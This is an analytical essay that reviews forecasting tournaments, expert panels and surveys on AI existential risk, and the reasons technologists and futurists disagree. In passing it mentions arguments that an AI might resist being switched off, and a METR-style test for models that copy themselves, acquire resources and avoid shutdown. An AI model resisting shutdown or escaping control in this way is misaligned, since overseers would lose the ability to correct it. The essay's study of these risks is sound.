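None of these studies compares people who build AI with futurists. *Why They Disagree* (Koçak, Puranam and Truong, 2025) comes closer by analysing interviews from the Lex Fridman podcast, whose guests include AI developers and prominent critics. It uses language models to summarise what guests said between 2018 and 2026 about AI's risks and to break each argument into its premises.

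One comparison is between Yann LeCun, a pioneer of deep learning, and the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy. LeCun argued that developers will improve AI gradually and that safe systems will help protect people from dangerous ones, much as spam filters block unwanted e-mail. Yampolskiy argued that controlling a superintelligence forever would require extraordinarily complex software with no faults, and that a single failure could be irreversible.

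Yampolskiy and LeCun both considered human extinction unacceptable. According to Koçak and colleagues, they disagreed about whether AI would advance slowly enough for safety measures to keep up, and about whether people could recover from a serious failure. Their views on the risk may depend on these two questions. Yampolskiy's argument would lose much of its force if he came to think that failures were recoverable, and a sudden jump in AI ability would weaken LeCun's.

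The same pattern appeared across the podcast's debates on existential risk. Koçak and colleagues paired 87 optimistic conclusions with 106 pessimistic ones and looked for the premises at the root of each disagreement. Beliefs about cause and effect accounted for 40% of these premises, forecasts for 26%, present or past facts for 19%, and values for only 11%.

Two doctoral students checked 200 of the extracted arguments, and both accepted 196 without reservation. This check is weaker than having two people code the arguments independently, because approving a plausible analysis is easier than producing the same one separately. They also checked the arguments against AI-written summaries, not the original conversations. Fridman chose the guests, so the percentages describe only one podcast. The results still suggest that more evidence about how AI behaves could narrow some disagreements, which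 would be much less likely if the two sides simply wanted different futures.

### Testimony collected for a cause

Palisade Research, an AI safety non-profit, runs frominside.ai, a collection of videos in which current and former employees of AI companies describe their fears. The project aims to bring these concerns directly to the public. *AI researchers warn companies rushing self-improving systems despite safety risk*, a September 2026 Reuters report carried by The Jerusalem Post, describes several of the speakers.

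Neel Nanda, a research scientist at Google DeepMind, put the chance that AI leads to human extinction at 10% or more and called this "ridiculously high". Juan Felipe Ceron Uribe, who works on alignment at OpenAI, said the leading companies were racing each other "kind of blindfolded". Geoffrey Irving, who has worked at both companies, told Reuters that they exaggerate how much of the problem is coordination, and that a company doing something very dangerous should "just slow down". Some participants said that AI companies celebrate employees who build new models more than those who urge caution.

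In the videos, some people with direct experience of these companies say under their own names that they are seriously afraid of what the companies are building. They also give reasons, which survey percentages don't include. Irving, for example, thinks companies could do more without waiting for their competitors. Marketing seems an unlikely explanation for an employee publicly accusing the industry of racing blindfolded, though critics often dismiss AI companies' warnings that way.

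The videos cannot show how common such fears are. Suppose an AI company has 2,000 researchers and a campaign group finds ten who will describe their fears on camera. It could find those ten whether 20 of the researchers were afraid or 1,800 were. Making more videos would not help, because the group has no reason to film people who aren't worried. Some frightened employees may also stay silent to protect their careers, so the fear could be either more or less common than the videos make it appear.

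A campaign may also leave out details that complicate its message. The company researcher who praised leaders for openly discussing the risks was speaking anonymously to Field and colleagues, and that praise would have fitted poorly into a collection of warnings. Field proposes that the US government hold regular anonymised interviews with researchers at the leading AI companies. If the interviewers chose names at random from staff lists and most of those people agreed to talk, they could estimate how common these fears are and learn the reasons for them.

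## What happens when concerned and sceptical forecasters argue it out

The Forecasting Research Institute (FRI), an American research group, has had people who disagree about AI risk explain their views to each other. In 2022 it ran a tournament in which superforecasters and experts discussed several threats to humanity. In 2023 it followed this with a smaller project for people who disagreed strongly about AI. The participants argued for weeks or months, and most ended up with views close to their original ones.

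### The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament

The tournament ran from June to October 2022 and had 169 participants, about half of them superforecasters. The 80 experts included both technologists and people who study humanity's long-run future. Of these, 32 specialised in AI, and the others worked on nuclear war, biological threats, climate change or long-run risks in general. FRI recruited the experts through research organisations and professional contacts, so they are not a random sample of any profession. About 42% of them had attended an effective altruism meetup, compared with 9% of the superforecasters.

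Ezra Karger, one of the organisers, described the tournament's four stages in the podcast interview *#200* (Rodriguez and Harris, 2024). Participants first made forecasts alone. They then joined teams made up only of superforecasters or only of experts, and revised their forecasts. Next, the organisers merged the teams so that the two groups had to deal with each other's arguments. Finally, each team saw other teams' forecasts and could revise once more. Participants also wrote more than five million words explaining their reasons.

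FRI gave cash prizes to people whose comments and explanations their teammates had voted most useful. It also set money aside to reward accurate short-term forecasts, using a proper scoring rule, under which people do best on average by reporting what they really believe. One such rule charges a penalty of (p − x)², where *p* is the stated probability and *x* is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. Someone who believes an event has a 30% chance expects a penalty of:

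0.3 × (1 − p)² + 0.7 × p²

This is smallest when *p* is 0.3, so exaggerating in either direction costs money on average.

A payment in 2100 would motivate hardly anyone, so FRI asked two kinds of question about the long-run risks. Participants gave their own probabilities without any reward for accuracy, and the tournament's headline figures come from these answers. They then earned rewards for predicting what the superforecasters and the experts would say. In a separate experiment with 1,500 members of the public, people rewarded for matching superforecasters did about as well as people rewarded for accuracy, and both groups did better than people with no such incentive. But that experiment used short-term questions, so it doesn't show that the method improves forecasts about 2100.

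These were the median forecasts at the end. The experts in the first two rows are the AI specialists, and those in the last two are experts from every field.

| Event before 2100 | Experts | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| AI kills more than 10% of humanity within five years | 12% | 2.13% |
| AI causes human extinction | 3% | 0.38% |
| Any cause kills more than 10% of humanity within five years | 20% | 9% |
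| Human extinction from any cause | 6% | 1% |

The 6% and 1% in the last row are easy to mistake for forecasts of extinction from AI, as Karger himself did later in the interview. One reason is that the AI experts' median forecast for extinction from AI was also 6%, though only before the discussions began.

#### Did the debate narrow the gap?

During the tournament, the AI experts' median for extinction from AI fell from 6% to 3%, and the superforecasters' fell from 0.5% to 0.38%. The gap shrank by about half, from 5.5 percentage points to 2.6, but the ratio fell only from 12 to about 8. All of the narrowing came from the experts, since the drop in the superforecasters' median would have widened the gap on its own.

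Something other than the superforecasters' arguments may have moved the experts. Karger pointed out that the news at the time could have reassured them, because people were starting to pay more attention to AI safety. Many more experts than superforecasters dropped out, too, although he thought those who left would not have changed their minds much. The change is statistically significant only if the forecasts are independent, which is doubtful because teammates had spent months talking to each other. Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025), in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk*, conclude that neither side "materially moved the other's views".

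The quality of the discussion varied. Karger recalled an expert who based a forecast on *The Precipice*, a book by the philosopher Toby Ord. A superforecaster replied that this was one philosopher's opinion and not evidence, and the two made no progress. In other exchanges, people changed their forecasts after someone reminded them of a fact.

The two groups disagreed more about the effects of advanced AI than about what it would be able to do. The experts' median date for advanced AI, which FRI defined by a long list of abilities, was 2046, and the superforecasters' was 2060. But the experts gave a 25% chance that the world economy would grow by more than 15% in a single year before 2100, while the superforecasters gave 2% to 3%. Participants who worried about AI tended to expect rapid progress, difficulty aligning the systems with human values, and widespread use of them anyway. The less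 worried expected progress to slow, or regulators and users to keep dangerous systems out of use.

The experts and superforecasters agreed on the chance of extinction from natural causes such as asteroids, which both groups put at about 0.004%. Forecasters can estimate the danger from asteroids using the record of past impacts, but they have no comparable record for AI. For nuclear war, where the evidence is also limited, specialists put the chance of extinction at 0.5% and superforecasters put it at 0.07%.

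Karger and colleagues suggest a psychological reason for the lack of agreement. People who carefully weighed the same evidence should have moved closer together, but people may instead look for evidence that confirms their views, especially when their forecasts won't be tested soon enough to embarrass them. In support, the researchers report that the strongest believers in AI risk made extreme forecasts for the distant future but not for the next few years, and overestimated other people's long-range forecasts.

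The first of these findings is weak evidence of bias, because an unbiased forecaster who expected the danger to come from systems much more capable than today's would also make ordinary forecasts for the next few years and alarming ones for later. Misjudging other people's forecasts is stronger evidence, because it suggests that some participants still had a poor idea of what others believed even after months of discussion.

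Both groups may also be unrepresentative. Three superforecasters told Karger they would not take part because they thought the experts were wrong about the risks, so the most dismissive superforecasters may be missing. The most worried experts may have been too busy working on the risks to join. *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* found that superforecasters and experts were about equally accurate overall on the tournament's short-term questions, so those results can't show which group to trust.

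### Eight weeks of argument about AI

After the results appeared, Scott Alexander suggested in Astral Codex Ten's *The Extinction Tournament* that many participants had never properly encountered the arguments about extinction from AI, and that a couple of months spent discussing them alongside a dozen other questions was too little time to absorb them. FRI had already run a project that could test this. *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk* (Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, 2024) describes the project, an "adversarial collaboration" in which opponents work together to find out why they disagree.

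The project took place in April and May 2023 and had 22 participants. The 11 sceptics, nine superforecasters and two experts, had all given extinction from AI a probability below 1% in the tournament. The 11 concerned participants were AI safety researchers and general researchers who knew a lot about AI. FRI expected them to put the risk above 10%, and found many of them through staff at Open Philanthropy, which funded the project. The size of the gap between the two groups reflects how FRI chose them, and the groups are not samples of technologists and futurists. The project can show whether such a gap closes, but not how common either view is.

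The sceptics began by reading a series of essays on AI by Holden Karnofsky of Open Philanthropy. Participants debated on an online forum, and every two weeks each had a video call with someone from the other group. On the calls they summarised each other's views and looked for evidence that might change their minds. FRI staff moderated about 35 of these calls and stepped in when forum discussions became combative. Most of the sceptics also attended question sessions with specialists in AI risk. The median sceptic spent 80 hours on the project, and the median concerned participant spent 31.

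Participants estimated the chance that AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100. The definition was unusually narrow, covering only human extinction or a collapse in which, for at least a million years, the population stays below one million or annual world output stays below $1 trillion. It would not include AI permanently ruling a large and prosperous human population.

| Group | Median before | Median after | Mean before | Mean after | Range after |
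|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sceptical | 0.1% | 0.12% | 0.54% | 0.46% | 0.0001% to 2% |
| Concerned | 25% | 20% | 28.4% | 23.8% | 2.4% to 55% |

Even at the end, the least worried member of the concerned group gave a higher estimate than the most worried sceptic. Six of the concerned participants lowered their estimates and none raised them, but little of this change was due to the sceptics. Three of the six said that the way governments and the public were responding to AI after OpenAI released GPT-4 that March had reassured them. Another had moved some probability from existential catastrophe to an AI takeover that fell short of one. Among the sceptics, five raised their estimates, four lowered them, and one corrected a typing error.

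Rosenberg and colleagues found moderate evidence against misunderstanding as the cause of the disagreement, since each group could summarise the other's arguments well. Karger saw no sign that 1,000 hours of discussion would have produced agreement. The sceptics had studied the case for concern and remained unpersuaded, which also counts against explaining scepticism mainly by unfamiliarity with safety research, as Field suggested for some AI experts. However, these sceptics had already kept their low estimates through one tournament, so they may have been harder to persuade than most people.

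### Scoring a crux

The participants and staff produced about 250 ideas for cruxes, most of them events that might happen by 2030. FRI turned 33 of the most promising into quick questions, which participants spent about ten minutes on, and developed four into longer ones that took about an hour. For each crux, participants estimated how likely the event was and how likely an existential catastrophe would be if the event happened.

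These answers also determine what the person should believe if the event does not happen. If *C* is the crux and *U* is the catastrophe:

P(U) = P(C) × P(U, if C happens) + P(not C) × P(U, if C does not happen)

Rosenberg and colleagues give the example of a concerned participant who puts the risk at 25%. She thinks a reassuring event has a 20% chance of happening, and that it would lower the risk to 6.2%. If it doesn't happen, her estimate should rise to 29.7%:

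0.2 × 6.2% + 0.8 × 29.7% = 25%

She can't know in advance which way her estimate will move, but she can work out how far she expects it to move. FRI calls a measure of this the "value of information". A question scores highly if its answer is uncertain and would change her estimate a lot. A question about an event that almost certainly won't happen scores poorly, however frightening the event would be.

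FRI compared each question with a perfect one, whose answer would reveal whether AI will cause the catastrophe. For at least half of the people in each group, the best question was at least 5–10% as informative as the perfect one. The example above is about that informative.

A second measure, the "value of discrimination", is the expected change in the gap between two people's forecasts once they learn the answer. One of the best cruxes was whether METR, an organisation that tests AI models, or a similar group would find by 2030 that a model could copy itself, acquire resources and avoid shutdown. For a typical pair of opponents, Rosenberg and colleagues expected the answer to reduce the gap from 22.7 percentage points to 21.5, or by about 5%.

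According to Rodriguez and Harris's interview with Karger, the sceptics gave this finding only about a 1% chance, but such a result would raise their estimate of the risk from 0.1% to 1%. If METR found nothing, their estimate would fall only to about 0.09%. The concerned group would learn more from a negative result, because it would mean several more years of progress without the dangerous abilities they expected.

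The 5% figure makes the sceptics look less willing to change their minds than they were. They started so close to zero that even a tenfold increase in their estimate, which would be a major shift, would narrow the gap by only about one percentage point. The figure also covers one question at a time, and the answers to several questions together might narrow the gap more. Even so, the cruxes explain little of the disagreement, and FRI had hoped to find some that explained much more.

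The groups also differed on what evidence would change their minds. The concerned group's highest-ranked cruxes were mostly about alignment, though one was about war between major powers, which could speed up investment in AI. The sceptics' highest-ranked cruxes were about new lethal technologies and demonstrations of AI seeking power in harmful ways. Near-term economic effects and many advances in AI's abilities, which people often argue about, were weak cruxes for both groups.

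One highly informative crux for each group was whether their own peers would change their minds. Rosenberg and colleagues think this would sway people probably because they would take it as a sign of important new evidence, although some might simply follow the group.

### The next thousand years

The two groups' forecasts were much closer when FRI asked about a longer period and a wider range of disasters. The disasters were human extinction caused by AI, a 50% fall in the human population caused by misaligned AI, and a collapse in human well-being to below 4 out of 10 caused by AI. The median concerned participant gave a 40% chance that at least one would happen in the next thousand years, and the median sceptic gave 30%.

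Karger concluded that much of the disagreement is about when AI will become dangerous. Other answers support this. The sceptics gave a median probability of 90% that AI would outperform humans in more than 95% of economically relevant cognitive work by 2100, and the concerned group gave 88%. But the concerned group's median date for AI to replace humans as the main force shaping the future was 2045, while the sceptics' was 2450. Some sceptics argued that AI would also need strong physical abilities to do severe harm, and that a long list of tasks would still require people.

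FRI changed both the period and the outcomes, so the 40% and 30% don't show how much each change mattered. The concerned group gave a 32% chance that AI would kill more than 60% of humanity within a five-year period before 2100, and the sceptics gave 1%, so including disasters that leave many survivors did not by itself bring the groups close together. The longer period probably mattered more, although the thousand-year question also covered low well-being.

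The sceptics still cared about the danger. One wrote that policy should be the same whether the chance of losing 60% of humanity was 1% or 25%, since both were "too damn high". Karger likewise wondered whether people who disagree about the probability might agree about what to do, which would make the argument over numbers less important, but the project did not test this.

### The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel

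Since June 2025, FRI has run monthly surveys of a larger group, the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), instead of asking opponents to persuade each other. Panel members give forecasts and written reasons for them. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) describes a panel of 339 experts: 76 computer scientists, 76 people from the AI industry, 68 economists and 119 specialists in AI policy. FRI also surveys 60 superforecasters and about 1,400 members of the public.

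FRI chose prominent people whom policymakers might consult, so the panel is not a random sample of AI researchers, but it does allow comparisons between people with different kinds of expertise. In the first three surveys, 32 of 408 comparisons between pairs of expert groups (7.8%) showed a statistically significant difference, when chance alone would produce about 20. Computer scientists, industry employees, economists and policy specialists gave broadly similar forecasts of AI's progress and effects, though these surveys did not cover catastrophe.

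#### A vote share reported as a probability

One early question described slow, moderate and rapid scenarios for AI progress by 2030. In the rapid scenario, AI would do years of research in days or weeks and outperform any human software engineer. Murphy and colleagues reported in November 2025 that the average expert saw a 23% chance that the world would most closely match the rapid scenario and a 28% chance that it would most closely match the slow one.

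The question had actually asked what percentage of the panel would choose each scenario in December 2030. A reader on the Effective Altruism Forum objected that the answers were therefore predicted vote shares, not probabilities. A forecast that a candidate will win 55% of the vote doesn't mean the candidate has a 55% chance of winning.

Two panellists could both answer 23% for the rapid scenario and mean entirely different things:

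- One thinks there is a 23% chance of progress so rapid that everyone on the panel will choose that scenario, and otherwise nobody will. Her average expected vote share is 0.23 × 100% + 0.77 × 0%, or 23%.
- Another is sure that progress will be moderate, but expects 23% of the panel to see it as rapid. He gives the rapid scenario no chance of winning the vote.

The predicted share equals the probability in the first case but not in the second, and readers cannot tell from the answers which case applies. FRI accepted the criticism and changed the wording. In the revised wording, the average expert expects 23% of panellists to say that the world most closely matches the rapid scenario. Asking about a vote lets FRI check the forecasts in 2030, but it does not measure each expert's own belief about how AI will develop.

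#### Risk in the slow and rapid scenarios

LEAP's ninth survey, which ran from 19 May to 10 June 2026, asked experts how likely AI was to cause the deaths of more than 10% of humanity within a five-year period. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026) reports the median answer. In the survey's slow scenario, AI is only a capable assistant to human workers. In the rapid scenario, it matches or surpasses the best people at both cognitive and physical tasks by 2030.

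| Catastrophe by | Slow progress | Rapid progress | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2030 | 0.08% | 1% | 12.5 |
| 2050 | 1% | 5% | 5 |
| 2100 | 2% | 10% | 5 |

The fivefold increase in the published summary applies to 2050 and 2100. The increase by 2030 is larger but starts from a tiny number. In written comments, both optimists and pessimists said rapid progress would leave governments and society less time to adapt. They disagreed about whether smaller disasters would prompt protective laws before a larger one killed a tenth of humanity.

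Faster progress may not explain the whole difference between the scenarios. Someone asked to imagine rapid progress may also assume that governments failed to regulate AI, or that countries were racing each other. FRI says only that the comparison partially identifies the additional risk from rapid progress.

Combining the table's figures into one overall probability would also require knowing how likely each scenario is. The 23% and 28% from the earlier question are predicted vote shares, so using them as the scenarios' probabilities would repeat the mistake that FRI corrected.

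The median expert attributed about 67% of catastrophic risk this century to AI if progress is rapid, and roughly 30% if it is slow. With rapid progress, the median expert saw about a 25% chance that two of the eight democracies among the world's ten largest economies would become authoritarian by 2040. That would be a disaster caused by people using AI, and it could happen without anyone losing control of it.

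Even the 10% for rapid progress is lower than the 12% that AI experts in the 2022 tournament gave for a catastrophe of the same size by 2100, with no assumption about the speed of progress. The choice of experts is a likely reason the later estimate is lower despite AI's enormous advances since 2022. LEAP includes many economists and policy specialists, while the tournament drew heavily on people with ties to effective altruism.

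In the tournament, the large disagreement between superforecasters and experts was about disasters that would kill hundreds of millions of people or everyone. For an event in which AI causes at least 50 deaths or $100 billion in damage by 2050, the median superforecaster gave a higher chance (70%) than the median expert (62%) or the median member of the public (35%). Experts and superforecasters both thought that if such an event happened by 2050, there was an even chance it would happen by 2035. They most often expected it to come from errors in critical infrastructure or from cyberattacks.

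### The MIT Delphi study

In late 2025, researchers at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) and the University of Queensland asked 272 specialists in AI risk, in three rounds, to assess 24 kinds of risk over the next five years. MIT Sloan's *International AI experts warn of potentially catastrophic risks from AI* (2026) reports that the experts gave 18 of the 24 risks more than a 10% chance of causing a catastrophe if current trends continue. Assuming reasonable and cost-effective precautions, they put five risks above 10%.

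Its threshold for a catastrophe was more than a million deaths, more than $100 billion in losses, or comparable harm. A cyberattack that caused $200 billion in losses but killed nobody could qualify, so the 10% is not comparable with LEAP's 10% for the deaths of a tenth of humanity. The risks also overlap, so adding up their probabilities would count some disasters more than once.

The experts included AI researchers, policy advisers and governance specialists, but the results combine their answers, so they do not show whether technologists differed from the others. The results also give no separate probability for losing control of AI. The closest category, AI with dangerous capabilities, was among the five that experts expected to cause the most severe harm, but it covers deliberate misuse as well as systems whose goals conflict with people's.

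## Why people with different backgrounds judge the risk differently

Participants in the Forecasting Research Institute's projects barely changed their views after months of argument, so most of what divided them was probably there before they met. At least six explanations could account for why people in different occupations judge the risk differently, and several could be true at once.

### Closeness to the work

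People further from scientific research tend to be more certain of its claims. Harry Collins, a sociologist who has followed the search for gravitational waves since 1972, sums this up as "distance lends enchantment". In *The Third Wave of Science Studies*, Collins and Evans (2002) call the scientists directly involved in a dispute its "core-set", which may be only a dozen people. These scientists constantly hear each other's objections, so they are slow to become certain. Other scientists become certain sooner because they follow the dispute through colleagues and journals, which simplify it. Small doubts are also of little use to people who have to act on the science, because they face yes-or-no decisions such as whether a government should fund a project.

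In Physics Today's *Questions and answers with Harry Collins* (2015), Collins says that scientific work looks more "decisively perfect—or wrong" from further away. Distance from AI research could therefore make people overconfident that the risk of superintelligence is low, or overconfident that it is high.

Donald MacKenzie studied the guidance systems of ballistic missiles. In *The Certainty Trough*, MacKenzie (1998) argues that the people who build a technology have some doubts about it, while those who use it or manage its use have fewer. People who distrust it or prefer a rival technology have the most. American supporters of bomber aircraft, for example, were more doubtful about the accuracy of missiles than the missiles' own engineers were. On a graph of uncertainty against distance from the technology, the users are in the trough. MacKenzie therefore rejects the simple expectation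 that the people closest to a technology trust it most and those who know nothing about it fear it.

The published results of O'Donovan and colleagues' survey of AI researchers don't establish that the researchers closest to the technology were more uncertain. The team claims they were, and that this supports "distance lends enchantment", the idea that people are more certain about a technology when they are further from it. The survey asked how much each person's job involved AI, and 75% answered "mostly", but the paper doesn't report whether these people were less certain than the rest. It does show that AI researchers have many different worries, but researchers can disagree with each other even if each is sure of their own opinion.

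The survey by O'Donovan and colleagues is also a poor test of MacKenzie's certainty trough. It compared researchers with the British public, but the trough concerns people one step away from the work, such as managers and investors. Asked what data AI companies should be allowed to use, 25% of the public answered "don't know", compared with 5% of researchers.

The Harvard audience provides some better evidence for Collins's idea. According to *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event*, attendees who had known only a little about the subject became more confident in their estimates after an hour of talk and discussion, by an average of 0.8 points on a five-point scale, compared with 0.3 points for the whole audience. Collins would expect a condensed account to have this effect, but only 15 attendees were in the less-informed group.

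The size of people's estimates suggests the opposite. The closer someone's estimate is to 50%, the less certain they are about whether the event will happen. By this measure, AI researchers, whose median estimate was 5%, are more certain than the guests at the Summit on Existential Security, whose median was 25%. The measure is imperfect, since someone can be sure that a chance is 50%, as with a coin toss.

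Builders can also miss faults that other people notice. Lahsen observed and interviewed climate modellers and the atmospheric scientists who worked with them, and found that modellers were sometimes worse than users at identifying their models' shortcomings. Lahsen also found it hard to separate the people who produced the models from those who used them. That distinction would also be hard to draw at an AI company whose researchers use its models in their own work.

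It is also unclear who counts as close to the problem. Someone who trains a program to read medical scans works closely with AI but not on controlling a superintelligence. If alignment researchers are the core-set for that problem, most AI researchers are one step removed, where Collins and Evans expect the most certainty. A fair test would have to define the groups in advance. Researchers could ask people who train the most capable models, other AI researchers, investors and ordinary readers to give a probability and say how confident they are in it.

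### Familiarity with the arguments about losing control

Field suggests that some of the scepticism among AI experts comes from not having heard the arguments for the risk, such as why an AI might resist being switched off. A third of the experts surveyed had never heard of the alignment problem or had only heard the name. Experts who knew the term "instrumental convergence" were less likely to believe that future AIs will be tools without goals of their own (29%, compared with 41% of the others). But only about 23 people knew the term well, so this gap could easily be due to chance.

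If unfamiliarity causes scepticism, teaching people the arguments should make them more worried. This happened to the newcomers at Harvard. After the event, those who had known least beforehand tended to give the highest estimates, the opposite of the pattern in Field's survey.

Other attempts to teach the arguments had little effect, including Field's short readings and the sceptics' weeks of study in the Forecasting Research Institute's project. Some of Field's participants understood the readings well enough to explain why they were unconvinced. One saw "no evidence, just the usual dramatic narrativization of events", and another objected that a trend on a graph cannot predict the future.

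Hearing the arguments for the first time may therefore matter more than studying them further. To test this, researchers could randomly assign AI engineers to equally good courses, each several weeks long, on the case for concern or the case against it, then survey both groups a year later. If everyone were taught only the case for concern, a rise in worry would show that people can be persuaded, but not that knowing more makes them worry.

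### Self-selection

Worried people may become risk specialists, while people who aren't worried go on to build AI. Suppose 1,000 students finish a course in machine learning. A hundred of them put the risk of catastrophe at 30%, and the other 900 put it at 3%. Half of the worried students and 2% of the others go into AI safety, and everyone else builds AI systems. The average estimates in the two professions are then:

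Safety: (50 × 30% + 18 × 3%) ÷ 68 = 22.9%

Building: (50 × 30% + 882 × 3%) ÷ 932 = 4.4%

The safety researchers' average is five times the builders', although nobody has learned anything or changed their mind.

A panel of risk specialists consists almost entirely of people who chose to work on AI risk. Of the 272 experts in *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, 269 had worked on it for at least two years. Only nine of the 227 who described their employer worked at a leading AI company. Career choice can also lower the average estimate among AI researchers, as the Harvard paper points out, because people who expect AI to kill everyone may not want to build it. Resignations have a similar effect, since the average level of worry at an AI company falls when a worried researcher leaves.

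Self-selection cannot explain why people change their minds about the risk without changing jobs, which Bart Selman says many AI researchers did in the years after the 2008–09 AAAI panel.

Following the same people over time would help separate the two effects. If future safety researchers are already more worried than their classmates when they begin their doctorates, self-selection contributes to the difference. If the difference appears only later, their research or their colleagues are a more likely cause.

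### Pay, funding and status

Financial interests can push people's judgements of the risk in either direction. Engineers who own shares in an AI company have a reason to believe that its products are safe, while safety researchers may depend on grants from people who believe that AI is dangerous. Alarm could also help a company's marketing by making its products seem extremely powerful.

Bareis, Ackerl and Heil (2026) reviewed 81 peer-reviewed papers on existential risk from AI and argue that alarming claims by prominent figures attract attention, political power and venture capital. Grba's *Insidious Imaginaries* (2025) similarly argues that research institutes tied to the AI industry help it spread speculation about what AI might do, and notes that technology money has supported the study of existential risk. These motives are plausible, but neither work measures their effect. Academic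 papers cannot show how much money an alarming claim raised, or whether the person who made it believed it.

Anonymous surveys are a better guide to what people privately believe. In AI Impacts' 2023 survey, industry and academic researchers gave the same median of 5%. This is evidence that working in industry has no large effect on estimates, but it is not conclusive, because financial reasons for calm and for alarm could cancel out, and industry researchers were less likely to reply. O'Donovan and colleagues found that researchers in companies were more likely than others to say that the public worries too much about AI. A financial interest in public calm could explain this, but people who are less worried may also be more willing to work for companies.

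Interests may also affect what people say without changing what they believe. Comparing employees' public statements with their anonymous answers would help reveal this, as would asking them again after they have left the company and sold their shares.

### Different starting points

Two people can find the same argument equally convincing and still reach very different conclusions, because they started from different estimates. Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability, describes how this happens:

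odds afterwards = odds beforehand × strength of the evidence

Suppose two people agree that a piece of evidence is 10 times more likely if a catastrophe is coming than if it is not. If one starts with a 0.1% probability of catastrophe, the evidence raises it to about 1%. If the other starts with 10%, the evidence raises it to about 53%. The first person would need evidence that is about 1,000 times more likely if a catastrophe is coming to reach 50%.

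People who trust base rates look at how often similar things have happened. No technology has ever wiped out humanity, so they start with a low estimate and want strong evidence before raising it. Others reply that we can learn little from the past about machines more intelligent than people, and pay more attention to how such machines might behave. People also choose different comparisons, and someone who compares superintelligence with earlier inventions will start with a lower estimate than someone who compares it with the arrival of a more capable species.

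Field connects this disagreement to a distinction drawn by the machine-learning researcher Jacob Steinhardt. People who take the "engineering approach" reason from past and present systems and look for problems that already exist or seem likely to get worse. People who take the "philosophy approach" think about the limits of very advanced systems and accept thought experiments that would be implausible with today's technology. An engineer may see the philosophy approach as science fiction, while a philosopher may think the engineering approach misses dangers that appear only when systems become far more capable.

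Bareis and colleagues are close to the engineering side. They argue that nobody can prove or disprove predictions of an AI catastrophe, and that researchers should examine the infrastructure, companies and institutions such a future would require. A supporter of the philosophical approach could accept this and still object that some dangers are too severe for us to wait for proof.

The best evidence that prior beliefs affect risk estimates comes from the 2022 forecasting tournament. Superforecasters gave lower estimates than specialists for extinction from both AI and nuclear war, so they may be sceptical about unprecedented disasters in general. But the same pattern could arise if people who worry more about a danger are more likely to specialise in it.

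It is less clear that people's initial estimates of the risk depend on their occupations. Field did not ask respondents how they reason, and many safety researchers run experiments on existing models. A more direct survey would ask people for their initial estimate and then how much each argument should change it. If engineers and futurists differed mainly in their initial estimates, more debate would probably do little to bring their views closer.

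### Different time horizons

People may agree about how dangerous advanced AI would be but disagree about when it will arrive. This could explain why the concerned and sceptical groups in the Forecasting Research Institute's project gave much closer risk estimates for the next thousand years than for the period to 2100.

Occupations may reinforce these differences. A product engineer has to focus on the next release, while a scholar of existential risk can spend a career on events that may be decades away. Asked what worries them, they may name different dangers simply because they are thinking about different periods.

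Differences in when people expected advanced AI to arrive explained little of the disagreement about risk among guests at the 2026 Summit on Existential Security. AI researchers also became less worried on average between 2022 and 2023, even though they expected human-level AI sooner.

Survey organisers could separate disagreement about timing from disagreement about danger by asking everyone to estimate the risk assuming superintelligence arrives. If timing is the main cause of the disagreement, the groups should give similar answers. Their estimates of the risk this century should also converge as it becomes clearer when superintelligence will arrive.

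### Region, seniority, sector and prior thought

Researchers' backgrounds make less difference in most surveys than the contrast between builders and futurists suggests:

- **Region:** O'Donovan and colleagues compared researchers in the UK with those elsewhere and found no substantial differences on the main issues. Their respondents worked in 92 countries, but the questionnaire was only in English and just 8% worked in China. In the Delphi study of AI risks, 79% of the experts who gave a region were from North America or Europe. Neither study is a good guide to opinion in Asia.
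- **Seniority:** It made little difference to AI researchers' answers about extremely bad outcomes in AI Impacts' 2023 survey. Müller and Bostrom's most-cited scientists were less worried than their AGI conference attendees, but the two groups differed in much more than seniority.
- **Sector:** In the University College London (UCL) survey, company researchers were more likely than others to name hype as their greatest worry (7% against 4%), and hardly any named environmental damage. Similar shares in every sector thought computer scientists were best placed to understand AI's risks. At the Harvard event, the 25 people affiliated with academia did not differ significantly from the 64 others on any measure.
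- **Prior thought:** This shows one of the clearer differences. In AI Impacts' survey, researchers who had thought a lot about smarter-than-human machines gave higher estimates of the risk than those who had thought little about them.

A link between people's backgrounds and their beliefs doesn't prove that background causes the beliefs. Beliefs may instead influence which career people choose, or a third factor may influence both. Someone who expects AI to become very powerful may, for that reason, both join an AI company and fear what it is building. Beliefs can also affect who replies to a survey, so respondents from two professions may differ even if the professions as a whole don't.

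Some differences will also appear by chance. O'Donovan and colleagues sorted worries into 51 categories and looked at five characteristics of the respondents, including gender and sector. Testing every combination would take 255 comparisons, and about 13 of them would pass the usual test of statistical significance even if none of the characteristics mattered. The team ran only some of these comparisons, and its strongest results are unlikely to be due to chance, but small differences deserve caution.

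Nobody can assign people to careers at random, so the closest practical experiment might be to admit people by lottery to an AI safety training programme that has more qualified applicants than places. Several years later, the organisers could compare how those admitted and those turned away judge the risk. Both groups would have wanted to work on safety, so a lasting difference would be due to the programme and what followed from it.

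### The company researchers of autumn 2026

The public statements of autumn 2026 do not fit the 2009 AAAI panel's description of sceptical AI researchers facing futurists with radical views. Jacob Coxon, who resigned from Anthropic on 8 September, had spent three years there and at OpenAI working on pretraining, the first main stage of building a language model. He accused both companies of "racing straight to self-improving superintelligence". According to *AI researchers say industry is 'gambling with our lives'* (Chivers, 2026), Coxon thought Anthropic was racing because it believed it was the only responsible company.

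Evan Hubinger supported Coxon and put the chance of extinction within a decade above 10%. He believed Anthropic was trying its best but said it had no plan to solve alignment for superintelligence and was "not clearly on track to" do so, according to Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race*. In the same article, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, warns that no company has solved alignment and monitoring well enough to keep "responsibly scaling at maximum speed for much longer".

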